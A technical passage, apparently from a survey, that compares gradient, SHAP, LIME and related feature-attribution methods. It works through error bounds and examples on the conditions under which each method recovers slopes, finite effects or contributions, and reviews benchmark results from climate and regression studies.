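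With several classes, the choice between explaining a logit and explaining a probability can determine whether a feature appears to matter at all. The gradient of a class's log-probability equals the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit gradients. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses this relationship in its training method. Suppose two classes have logits x + y and x. Raising x raises both logits equally, so the first logit has a slope of 1 in x, but the probability of the first class has a slope of zero.

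The choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability also affects SHAP, because its value for x can be large for the logit but must be zero for the probability. Sarpong and Commey define attributions for the logit throughout their survey, but an applicant who cares about her predicted probability of default needs an explanation of the probability.

### Directions that real data never take

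A partial derivative moves one feature alone, but in real data features often move together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and average 0, and the model is

f(x₁, x₂) = 6x₁ − 5x₂.

On every input that resembles the data, the output equals the common value of the two features, but the gradient is (6, −5), which suggests two strong and opposing effects. Only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions on the data, so a model with weights of 1/2 and 1/2 would have the same training loss, apart from any penalty on large weights.

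Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split a gradient into a part that points along the data and a part that points away from it. In the example, the first part is (0.5, 0.5), and the second, (5.5, −5.5), accounts for 99 per cent of the gradient's squared length. They prove that movements away from the data account for the same share of the model's response to very small random noise. A gradient therefore points mostly along the data only if the model is robust to small movements away from it.

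SHAP is open to the objection usually raised against gradients, that they describe inputs that never occur. At the input (2, 2), interventional SHAP assigns 12 and −10 to the two features because it evaluates unrealistic mixtures such as (2, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the same values. Its path from (0, 0) stays among realistic inputs, but each partial derivative describes a step away from them.

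SHAP can also register effects that the gradient misses. One example, with the same data, is the model x₁ + 10 × max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1), whose second term is zero when the features are equal or nearly equal. At (2, 2), the gradient is (1, 0), and Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives (2, 0). SHAP with that baseline gives (7, −5), because it includes the mixture (2, 0), where the model's output is 12. Behaviour that the model never shows on realistic inputs therefore dominates the explanation. LIME can have the same problem if its samples separate features that normally move together.

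Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern in 2017, noting that Shapley calculations combine parts of the input with parts of the baseline, and that some of these combinations may be very different from anything in the training data. They speculated that this might distort the attributions, and the example confirms that it can.

Conditional SHAP avoids such mixtures and assigns (1, 1) in both examples. But it would assign the same values to any model that produces these outputs on the data, so it can again credit a feature that the model ignores. It also requires estimating the average output for each combination of known feature values, which is difficult with many features.

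### Do large gradients mark the features that matter?

Researchers often treat pixels with large gradients as the ones that matter most for a classification. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption on image classifiers of the time. They built on an earlier test by Hooker and colleagues, which removes pixels and retrains the model. Their version has four steps:

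1. Train a classifier and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k per cent of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k per cent. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new model with the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy on the bottom pixels from the test accuracy on the top pixels.

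A useful ranking should score above zero, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Shah and colleagues tested values of k from 5 to 100 per cent and averaged five runs for each.

For small fully connected networks, the score was positive on photographs of house numbers but mostly no better than random on pictures of clothing. For larger convolutional networks (ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet), the score was negative whenever k was below 40 per cent, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. With k at 20 per cent, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points. Using gradients of the loss instead of the logit also gave negative scores for the ResNets when k was below 30 per cent.

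Adversarial training changed the result. It trains a network on images with small alterations chosen to cause errors, which makes the network more robust. The gradients of the robust networks identified the more useful pixels on all four datasets, and the three additional architectures scored roughly 15 points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had already reported that gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features that people notice, such as edges.

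One weakness of the retraining test is that the new models may not use the same features as the original. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) adds that the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class, which biases tests that fill the gaps with a fixed value. Shah and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with random noise in place of zeros and got the same results, but noise may still leave the pattern visible.

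They therefore built a dataset in which they knew where the relevant information was. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Standard networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed the predicted class. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

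Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients were marking places where a digit could have appeared, an effect they call feature leakage. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients of standard networks no longer highlighted the pattern.

In a simplified version of the dataset, each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and all the others are zero. The sign of the nonzero coordinate determines the class. Standard networks with one hidden layer had equally large gradients in all of the first five coordinates, and Shah and colleagues prove a corresponding result for networks of unlimited width. With a baseline of all zeros, however, each input differs from the baseline in only one coordinate, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients must assign the whole difference in output to that coordinate, whatever the network has learned.

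The gradient gives the correct slope here, since a small signal in any of the other four coordinates would change the output. But all five slopes are equal, so they don't show a user which part of this input led to the prediction.

This advantage does not fully extend to BlockMNIST. Shah and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three other methods also highlighted the irrelevant pattern when applied to standard networks, but they did not test SHAP or LIME. Integrated Gradients can give the pattern's lines nonzero attribution because they differ from a black baseline. Occlusion, one of the other three methods, covers patches of the image and records the change in output. Its result suggests that the pattern slightly affected the networks' scores, even though blanking it out rarely changed the predicted class.

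Later work suggests that leakage comes from the network as well as the gradient. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still found substantial leakage with Integrated Gradients in a standard network that was 99.17 per cent accurate. Correcting the network with a single cleaned example markedly reduced the leakage without lowering the network's accuracy. Yang and colleagues also reduced leakage by changing how they trained the network, which worked better than directly penalising large gradients.

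Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation for the robust networks. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that gives the true probability of each class, lie only in directions that carry information about the class. Their experiments suggest that several kinds of robust training bring the gradients of ordinary networks closer to this ideal, although too much robustness reduces accuracy.

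Gradients can also miss a feature that a network has wrongly learned to use. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) compared attribution methods on photographs of faces, including a class in which dark hair occurred together with glasses. Every method except the plain gradient revealed this spurious correlation. On chest X-rays with an artificial marker, the full-gradient method highlighted the marker perfectly, while the maps from the gradient and SmoothGrad looked mostly random. These results were judged by eye, but they suggest that a person checking the model with a gradient map could have overlooked the marker.

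## Conditions under which each method recovers the effect of changing a feature

People who ask how much a feature matters may want any of three numbers: the local slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, the contribution against a background, or the finite effect of a stated step h,

f(x + heᵢ) − f(x),

where x + heᵢ is the input with h added to feature i.

In a linear model, a feature with weight wᵢ has slope wᵢ. Changing the feature by h changes the output by wᵢh, and the feature's contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − E Xᵢ), where E Xᵢ is its background mean. If h and xᵢ − E Xᵢ are known, any one of these three quantities is usually enough to calculate the other two. These conversions fail in different ways when the model has curvature, interactions or jumps.

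### The gradient and a step of stated size

Suppose the slope in feature i changes by at most L per unit as the feature moves from xᵢ to xᵢ + h. The finite effect adds up the slopes along the way:

f(x + heᵢ) − f(x) = ∫₀ʰ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + teᵢ) dt.

The gradient method uses the starting slope for the whole journey. At distance t the true slope differs from it by at most Lt, and these differences add up to at most ∫₀ʰ Lt dt. Therefore

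| f(x + heᵢ) − f(x) − h ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) | ≤ Lh²/2.

For example, if a credit model's logit falls by 0.02 for every point of credit score and an applicant's predicted risk of default is 20 per cent, her slope is −0.02 × 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.0032, or −0.32 percentage points of risk per point of score. The curvature of the logistic function limits L to about 0.0000385.

| Extra points of score | Change predicted by the gradient (percentage points) | True change | Error | Bound Lh²/2 |
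|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.2 | −3.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50 | −16.0 | −11.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 100 | −32.0 | −16.7 | 15.3 | 19.2 |

For 10 points the gradient is good enough for most purposes. For 100 points it predicts a negative probability.

The bound also guarantees that the gradient gives the right sign for the change if h is below 2|∂f/∂xᵢ|/L, because the predicted change is then larger than the largest possible error. Here that limit is about 166 points, so any smaller increase in score must lower this applicant's risk.

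When several features change together, the partial derivatives miss the interaction between them. If both features of the product x₁x₂ increase by 1 from (1, 1), the gradient predicts a rise of 2, but the output rises by 3. Each partial derivative is exact when only its own feature changes, because the product is linear in each feature.

If a ReLU network has a kink between xᵢ and xᵢ + h, no finite L bounds how fast its slope changes over that step. If we know only that slopes never exceed M in size, the error in the gradient's estimate can be as large as 2Mh, for instance when the slope switches from M to −M just beyond the input. Shortening the step may not reduce the relative error until the step no longer reaches the kink. Saturation can cause the opposite error, in which the gradient is near zero at the input but a larger step changes the output.

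### From one SHAP value to a slope

In a linear model, dividing a SHAP value by xᵢ − E Xᵢ returns the weight, except when the feature is at its mean. The step bound shows how well this works in an additive model with curved terms. There the SHAP value is the average of fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(Xᵢ) over the background, and each of these differences is a finite effect with step xᵢ − Xᵢ. Applying the bound to each one and averaging gives

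| φᵢ − fᵢ′(xᵢ)(xᵢ − E Xᵢ) | ≤ (L/2) E(xᵢ − Xᵢ)²,

provided that L limits the curvature over the whole range of the background.

Now let D be the distance from xᵢ to the background mean and s the standard deviation of the feature. The average squared distance is D² + s², so the slope recovered by division is off by at most

(L/2) × (D + s²/D).

This bound is smallest when D equals s, where it is still Ls, and it grows without limit as the feature approaches its mean. The function x² attains the bound.

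If credit score is the only feature in the logistic model and has a standard deviation of 50 points, the best guarantee is that the error is at most 0.19 percentage points per point of credit score. The applicant's true slope is 0.32, so dividing her SHAP value by a distance could miss it by more than half, even though the model is smooth and has no interactions.

Multiplying the gradient by xᵢ − E Xᵢ gives the feature's contribution exactly in a linear model and approximately in a gently curved additive model.

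First-order approximations can also track Shapley values in more complicated settings. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, used local slopes to convert SHAP values for a trading model's portfolio weights into attributions for the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. The results correlated with directly estimated Shapley values at about 0.76 for boosted trees and 0.90 for a neural network. Such a correlation gives little information about the error in any single attribution.

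### The slope of a SHAP curve

Several SHAP values contain more than one. Keep the background and the other features fixed, move feature i, and plot φᵢ against xᵢ. In an additive model φᵢ equals fᵢ(xᵢ) minus a constant, so the slope of this plot is the true slope at every point. The difference between two SHAP values is also the exact finite effect:

φᵢ(x + heᵢ) − φᵢ(x) = fᵢ(xᵢ + h) − fᵢ(xᵢ).

In the insurance model x₁ − x₂², the SHAP value of x₂ at x₂ = 4 is −3 with the narrow background and +12 with the wide one. At x₂ = 5, the values are −12 and +3. With either background, the SHAP value changes by −9, which is the true effect of raising x₂ from 4 to 5, although the two backgrounds give values of opposite sign at each point.

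Interactions spoil the result, and differentiating the SHAP formula shows how. In each term, v(S ∪ {i}) depends on xᵢ but v(S) does not, since feature i takes background values there. Hence

∂φᵢ/∂xᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × E[ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the mixed input ],

where the mixed input keeps the features in S and feature i from x, and takes the rest from the background. The weights add up to 1, so the slope of the SHAP curve is an average of partial derivatives at mixed inputs. The partial derivative at x itself enters only when S contains all the other features, and that set has a weight of 1/d. In a model with 20 features, the slope the user wants makes up 5 per cent of the average.

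In the earlier example, x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ with mean-zero features, the true slope in x₁ at x₂ = −0.7 is −0.4, and its average over the background is +1. The slope of the SHAP curve is the mean of these two values, +0.3. Raising x₁ therefore increases its SHAP value but lowers the model's output.

A scatter plot of the SHAP value φᵢ against xᵢ for many people can reveal some interactions between features. In an additive model, all the points lie on one curve. If two people have the same xᵢ but different SHAP values for it, computed exactly with the same background, then the feature interacts with others, and the slope of the plotted points does not reliably show how the model's output changes with xᵢ for either person.

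### Monotone models

A lender may require that predicted risk never rise as credit score increases, whatever fixed values the other features take. This monotonicity makes the sign of a SHAP value predictable, but the sign still does not show whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the prediction.

With a single baseline b, SHAP averages the differences between the model's output at xᵢ and its output at bᵢ, holding the other features fixed in each comparison. If the model is increasing in feature i, every difference is at least zero when xᵢ is above bᵢ and at most zero when xᵢ is below it, so the same is true of the average. If the model is decreasing, the signs are reversed. A user who knows the direction can therefore tell from the sign of a nonzero SHAP value whether xᵢ is above or below bᵢ. If the user knows only that the model is monotone in feature i, dividing a nonzero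 SHAP value by xᵢ − bᵢ gives a number whose sign is the direction.

When the background contains many inputs, the argument holds only if xᵢ lies above all of their values or below all of them. Otherwise, the SHAP value can be negative even when xᵢ is above its mean. For example, suppose f(x) = x² for x ≥ 0, and half the background inputs are at x = 0 and half at x = 10. At x = 6, the feature is above its mean of 5, but the output of 36 is below the average output of 50. The SHAP value is therefore −14, even though increasing x would raise the output.

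### A baseline that closes in on the input

SHAP recovers the gradient if the baseline approaches the input from one side. When the baseline is x − h, with h subtracted from every feature, the SHAP value of feature i averages the changes in output when that feature goes from xᵢ − h to xᵢ and every other feature j is held at either xⱼ or xⱼ − h. By the mean value theorem, each change equals h times the partial derivative with respect to feature i at some point along the move. Dividing the SHAP value by h therefore gives an average of these partial derivatives, taken at points that approach x as h shrinks.

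All of these points lie within h of x in every feature. If the partial derivative is continuous near x, its values at these points approach ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) as h shrinks, and so does their average. Therefore φᵢ/h tends to the gradient. If the features have different units, the same argument works with a separate step for each, as long as all the steps shrink to zero.

For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), φ₁/h is 1 − h/2, which equals 1/2 for h = 1, 0.95 for h = 0.1, and 0.995 for h = 0.01. Integrated Gradients gives the same values for this function. In general, it also has the same limit as h goes to 0, because the whole path from the baseline shrinks towards x.

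The theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved about complete and linear methods still holds, but it requires some of the background to lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, and here the baseline is inside it. A practitioner has little reason to compute slopes this way, because exact SHAP needs 2^d model evaluations for d features, whereas changing each feature once needs d + 1. Rounding can also hide the effect of very small steps. In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the computed output sometimes did not change when a feature moved by less than 1 per cent of its range.

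A baseline that differs from x in only one feature recovers a finite effect exactly. If bᵢ = xᵢ + h and the other features equal those of x, the other features receive zero attribution, so completeness gives φᵢ = f(x) − f(x + heᵢ), which is the finite effect with its sign reversed. This holds for any model, including one with interactions or jumps, and amounts to running the model twice and subtracting the outputs.

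### Neighbourhood SHAP

Neighbourhood SHAP also uses a background closer to the input x being explained, but draws it from all directions around x. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues weight each background input X by exp(−D(x, X)²/σ²), where D measures distance over the absent features and σ sets the width. They then divide by the total weight, which makes v(S) a weighted average over nearby inputs. A very large σ gives ordinary SHAP values.

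As the width shrinks, the values vanish, and rescaling them does not produce the slope. For a single feature with a smooth curve f and data density p, expand f around x and average over the weighted neighbours. For small σ this gives

φ ≈ −(σ²/2) × [ f′(x) p′(x)/p(x) + f″(x)/2 ].

The slope f′ appears only multiplied by p′, the slope of the data density. Where data are equally common on both sides of x, the first term is zero and only the curvature remains, so the method gives a negative value at the bottom of a dip. Elsewhere, the first term has the same sign as f′ if the density falls as x increases, and the opposite sign if the density rises.

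For the line 3x with a standard normal background, ordinary SHAP gives 3 at x = 1. Neighbourhood SHAP gives 0.33 at σ = 0.5 and 0.015 at σ = 0.1. At x = −1, all three values have the same size but are negative, although the slope is 3 everywhere.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate what Neighbourhood SHAP adds with a model of daily bicycle rentals. For one hot day, with a normalised temperature of 0.82, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive value, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small width gave it a negative one. The correlation between temperature and rentals was +0.47 over the whole dataset but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of that temperature. In the Boston house-price data, they examined a house in a district where 18.76 per cent of residents were classed as lower-status. Ordinary SHAP gave this share a negative value, and Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a positive one. The share's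 correlation with price was −0.76 overall but +0.15 among districts within one percentage point of 18.76 per cent.

These sign changes agree with the local trends. This agreement is expected from the formula above when values are unusually high, because fewer data points lie above them than below. At an unusually low value, the same method would tend to give the sign opposite to the slope.

The method also replaces absent features with values from similar inputs, so it evaluates the model on fewer unrealistic mixtures. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tried it on a deliberately deceptive model of criminal reoffending, which used race on realistic inputs and an irrelevant column on artificial ones. With σ = 0.5, the irrelevant column had no effect on the local attributions, and race stood out more than under ordinary SHAP. They recommend plotting the attributions over a range of widths, which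 requires new weights but no new model evaluations.

The user must choose a distance measure and a neighbourhood width. Small widths make the estimates noisy where data are sparse. In tests with a boosted-tree model on four datasets, attributions from narrower neighbourhoods better predicted outputs at nearby inputs. The advantage was smaller with many features, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain by the difficulty of measuring distance in high dimensions.

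### Scores computed from derivatives

Another way to combine the two ideas is to keep the Shapley formula and change the payoff. Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, define the importance of a set of features from products of partial derivatives, averaged over the input distribution. The payoff of a set is the sum of E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] over its members plus the sum of |E[∂f/∂xᵢ ∂f/∂xⱼ]| over its pairs. Each pair's term arrives when the second of the two features joins, which is feature i in half of the orders. The Shapley value is therefore

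φᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] + ½ Σ_{j≠i} |E[∂f/∂xᵢ ∂f/∂xⱼ]|.

This formula avoids the sum over 2^d sets. Scoring one feature takes d averages, and scoring all of them takes d + d(d − 1)/2. Since no term is negative, effects cannot cancel as they can in SHAP. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.3, both features score 6.1. A score of zero means that the slope is zero almost everywhere in the distribution. For a smooth model on a connected range of inputs, this means the model's output does not depend on the feature there.

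The score describes a model over a whole distribution, so it doesn't show how changing a feature would affect the prediction for one applicant. It also discards the sign of the effect. The cross terms don't measure interaction, since they appear even in a linear model, which has none. For 3x₁ − x₂, the squared slopes are 9 and 1 and the cross term is 3, which gives scores of 10.5 and 2.5. In a model of Ebola transmission with eight parameters, Duan and Ökten found that three parameters had much larger shares under their measure than under one based on squared derivatives alone. They attribute the gap to interactions, but cross terms can produce such a gap without any interaction, as in the linear example.

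Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, keep several derivatives apart instead of merging them into one score. They report four numbers for each feature:

- impact, the average absolute slope over a dataset
- volatility, the variance of the slope
- non-linearity, the average absolute second derivative in the feature
- interaction, the sum over other features of the average absolute mixed second derivative.

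The last three relate directly to the conditions above. Zero interaction means the feature enters additively, so its SHAP curve has the correct slope. Low non-linearity suggests the gradient will remain accurate over a larger step but does not guarantee it, because the error bound requires a limit on curvature near one input, and an average can hide a sharp bend there.

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so Najafi and colleagues replace each ReLU with Softplus, a smooth approximation, during the analysis. They therefore report the curvature of the smoothed network, which depends on how strongly they smooth it. Computing interaction scores requires the full matrix of second derivatives, whose size grows with the square of the number of features.

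On California house prices, the impact scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the average absolute SHAP values. This is not very surprising, because in a linear model the average absolute SHAP value is |wᵢ| times the feature's average distance from its mean, and Najafi and colleagues put all features on a common scale before taking derivatives. The agreement between averages does not mean that an individual SHAP value approximates a slope.

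### Neighbourhoods and prior knowledge

Whichever method is used, the user needs to specify how large a change they have in mind. As Bilodeau and colleagues summarise it, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that for every perturbation-based attribution method there is some neighbourhood in which the attribution does not match the model. In the earlier example of sin(5x), the best-fitting line is steep for narrow samples and nearly flat for wide ones, so one number cannot describe both. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their own theorem is a stronger negative result for complete and linear methods, because it shows that the mismatch can occur in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

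The conditions in this section also assume knowledge about the model, such as a limit on its curvature or the absence of interactions. Günther and colleagues make the role of such knowledge precise. In symbols, their definition of an informative explanation is

R(F_explain) < R(F_predict),

where F_predict contains the possible models that give the observed prediction, F_explain contains those that also give the observed explanation, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set fits random labels σₖ of +1 or −1 on a random sample of n inputs xₖ:

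R(F) = E sup_{g∈F} (1/n) Σₖ σₖ g(xₖ).

An explanation can rule out some models without being informative. In a decision tree of depth 3, the gradient at a typical input is zero. Knowing this rules out trees with a threshold exactly at that input, but the remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as the full set of depth-3 trees.

The gradient is informative under conditions close to those for the error bound. Besides the result on limited steepness and curvature, Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is informative for polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients, but uninformative if the class includes polynomials of every degree. Too much prior knowledge can also make the gradient uninformative. If all the models in the class have the same gradient, reporting it rules out none of them.

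SHAP has difficulty partly because it provides fewer equations than unknowns. With d features and a known prediction, the SHAP values give d equations, but the formula contains 2^d − 1 unknown averages v(S). With 10 features, that is 10 equations for 1,023 unknowns. Whether the equations help depends on how freely the model can vary. If the model is constant on each cell of a known grid and the data can fall in every cell, SHAP is informative for large enough samples. The proof uses completeness, which fixes the model's average output.

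The result reverses when the data occupy only part of the space. In an example with two features that are always equal, Günther and colleagues consider grid models whose average output is known to be zero. Changing such a model's outputs in cells that contain no data can produce any permitted SHAP values without altering any prediction on real inputs. The SHAP values then carry no information about the model's predictions in use.

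An informative explanation need not recover any of the three targets, because the definition requires only that it narrow down the model to some degree. An explanation that fails even this weak requirement has a serious defect. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

### Querying the model directly

A user who can run the model and knows how much they want to change a feature doesn't need an attribution. The difference f(x + heᵢ) − f(x) is the exact effect of changing feature i by h. For example, the applicant with a predicted risk of 20 per cent can enter a score 50 points higher and see the predicted risk fall to 8.4 per cent.

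Finding out whether any change within a range would matter takes more evaluations. Suppose the model's slope is at most M, and the user wants to know whether some increase of up to δ in a feature raises the output by at least ε or no such increase raises it at all. If the output rises by ε at some point, it must stay above its starting value for a distance of ε/M on either side. That stretch has length 2ε/M, so a random query in the range hits it with probability 2ε/(Mδ).

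In Theorem 5.1, Bilodeau and colleagues use this to analyse a test that makes n random queries and reports an effect if any of them raises the output. The test never reports an effect where there is none, so its true-negative rate is 1. Its true-positive rate is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Mδ))ⁿ,

which approaches 1 as n grows. No test based on SHAP has such a guarantee, even if the user knows M.

When p features change together, the probability of a hit falls to (2ε/(Mδ))^p. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels under a possible watermark, with M = 1, changes of up to 0.05 and an effect of 0.01. The probability of a hit on each query is then 0.4¹⁰, about one in 9,500, so detecting an effect 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

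That figure holds only if the largest output is away from the edge of the range. If the output rises with every pixel, its maximum is in a corner, and only half of the stretch in each direction falls inside the range. The worst-case chance of a hit is then 0.2¹⁰, so about 22 million random queries are needed, roughly a thousand times as many. A regular grid avoids this problem because three evenly spaced values per pixel put every point of the range within 0.0084 of a grid point in each coordinate, closer than the required 0.01. Querying all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations therefore detects the effect with certainty, and a single feature needs only three queries.

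Without more knowledge of the model, the number of queries needed must grow exponentially with the number of features, p. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a class of this kind, the two rates of any test with n queries add up to at most 1 plus n divided by a number that grows exponentially with p. That number is 1,024 in the ten-pixel example. The limit applies even if the test also uses the gradient at each query, because a small bump elsewhere in the range would not change the outputs or gradients at the queried points.

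### Targets, methods and conditions

When features interact, a feature's contribution is defined only by the rule that divides the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients use different rules, so they can give different contributions without either being wrong.

| Target | Method | Condition | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
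| Local slope | Gradient | The model is differentiable at the input | Steps, as in tree ensembles |
| Local slope | Gaussian LIME | Smooth model, narrow width, negligible penalty | Wide neighbourhoods, jumps |
| Local slope | SHAP value divided by xᵢ − E Xᵢ | Linear model | At the mean; error can reach Ls or more with curvature |
| Local slope | Slope of the SHAP curve | The feature enters additively | Interactions |
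| Local slope | SHAP value divided by h, baseline x − h | Continuous gradient, small h | A background that stays away from the input |
| Finite effect | Gradient times h | Error at most Lh²/2 | Large steps, kinks, saturation |
| Finite effect | Difference between two SHAP values | The feature enters additively; same background | Interactions |
| Finite effect | Two model evaluations | Access to the model and a stated step | Searching many features over a range |
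| Direction of the effect | Sign of φᵢ/(xᵢ − bᵢ), single baseline b | Monotone model, nonzero SHAP value | Models that rise and fall |
| Contribution | SHAP | A stated background | Any question about a different background |
| Contribution | Gradient times xᵢ − E Xᵢ | Linear model; in an additive one, error at most (L/2) E(xᵢ − Xᵢ)² | Saturation, strong curvature, interactions |

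## Tests on models and systems whose true effects are known

To score an attribution method, researchers need to know the correct value for each feature. Real data do not come with these values, so researchers use functions simple enough to work out by hand, or physical systems whose equations they know. They still have to decide whether the correct value is a slope or a contribution, and this choice largely determines which methods score well.

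### Contributions in a synthetic climate

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built an early benchmark of this kind. Each input is an artificial map of sea surface temperatures at 458 points around the globe, recorded as departures from the seasonal average. The response is additive:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each Cᵢ is made of connected straight segments with random slopes, and it equals zero when the temperature is average. Because the researchers built these functions themselves, they know that the correct attribution for point i is Cᵢ(xᵢ), its contribution relative to a map on which every temperature is average.

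A ReLU network trained on 900,000 maps explained slightly over 99 per cent of the variance in the response on another 100,000. A linear regression explained only 65 per cent. For each test map, a method's 458 attributions were correlated with the known true effects.

| Method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 |
| SmoothGrad | about 0 |
| Gradient times input | about 0.8 |
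| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion (set one point to zero and record the change) | about 0.8 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, basic rule | about 0.8 |

The gradient would score about zero here even if it measured every slope perfectly. A positive slope usually goes with a positive contribution where the sea is warmer than average, and with a negative contribution where it is colder. Most maps contain both kinds of point, so the two patterns tend to cancel. If the response were purely linear, they would cancel exactly on average, because the maps x and −x are equally likely and have the same slopes but opposite contributions.

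Integrated Gradients and occlusion both give exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) for an additive function, so apart from small numerical errors, the scores of 0.8 fall short of a perfect match with the key because the network did not learn F perfectly. One likely cause is that neighbouring points have similar temperatures, which lets a network shift weight from one point to another with little effect on its predictions. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied gradient times input to the linear regression, the average correlation was only about 0.55, although this method gives the contributions of a linear model exactly.

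They warn that the known effects are a fair test only if the network fits almost perfectly. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* sets the same condition for a later benchmark with convolutional networks, whose test accuracy was slightly above 99 per cent. The climate results suggest that even such a fit can leave sizeable errors in what the network has learned about individual features.

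The climate benchmark did not include SHAP or LIME. Because the formula for F is additive, SHAP values for F with a baseline of zero would match the answer key exactly.

### Slopes in logistic regression

In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) trained logistic regression models on three datasets with continuous features and used the fitted weights as ground truth. The logit in these models is a weighted sum of the features, so each weight is the slope of the logit in one feature. Ranking the features by the slope of the probability gives the same order.

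For each test input, they compared the order of the attributions with the order of the weights, using Spearman's rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. They included SILO, which fits a linear model to training examples that a random forest groups with the input.

| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
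| Diabetes (8 features) | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |

The gradient's perfect score follows from the algebra. LIME scored almost perfectly on all three datasets, and its few errors mostly involved features with similar weights. SILO did well on two of the datasets but often ranked features wrongly on the breast cancer data.

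The scores for the first woman in the diabetes test set show what went wrong for SHAP.

| Feature | Weight | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 4.920 | 0.934 | 0.153 | 0.041 |
| Body mass index | 2.855 | 0.542 | 0.063 | −0.006 |
| Pregnancies | 1.350 | 0.256 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| Skin thickness | 0.581 | 0.110 | 0.018 | −0.002 |
| Blood pressure | −0.734 | −0.139 | −0.022 | −0.011 |

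Body mass index has the second-largest weight, but SHAP gives it a small negative value. The earlier formula for linear models gives such a value if her body mass index is slightly below the background average. The model would still predict a higher risk if her body mass index rose.

Potyka and colleagues say the SHAP values look quite random, and suggest that SHAP relies too heavily on sampling when features are continuous. Better sampling would not have helped much, because even an exact SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, and that distance is positive for some features and negative for others. This causes the same cancellation that gave the gradient a score of zero in the climate benchmark, so SHAP scores near zero here.

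LIME's scores suggest that it was fitting slopes rather than comparing bins, since binned LIME's coefficients can change sign from one bin to the next. The result therefore supports Gaussian LIME on a nearly linear function, where theory predicts it should do well.

The researchers repeated the comparison on small neural networks with five hidden layers of eight units. They had no known weights for these networks, so they used each network's own gradient as the reference. LIME's average correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, and SHAP's from 0.26 to 0.30.

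### Contributions in linear and logistic regression

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, also used fitted weights, but their key for feature j was wⱼxⱼ, the weight times the feature's value, which gives its contribution relative to zero. They ranked the attributions and the key by absolute value and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation on 20 regression and 20 classification datasets.

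Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with that feature's values from other rows of the data and averages the change in output. For classification, they used logistic regression and naive Bayes, two classifiers whose log odds are a sum of one term per feature.

The table shows average correlations. The two rows that split the logistic regression datasets by feature type are averages calculated from the individual results.

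| Models | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 20 datasets | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression, 20 datasets | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Logistic regression, 6 datasets with only numerical features | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, 14 datasets with some categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes, 20 datasets | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

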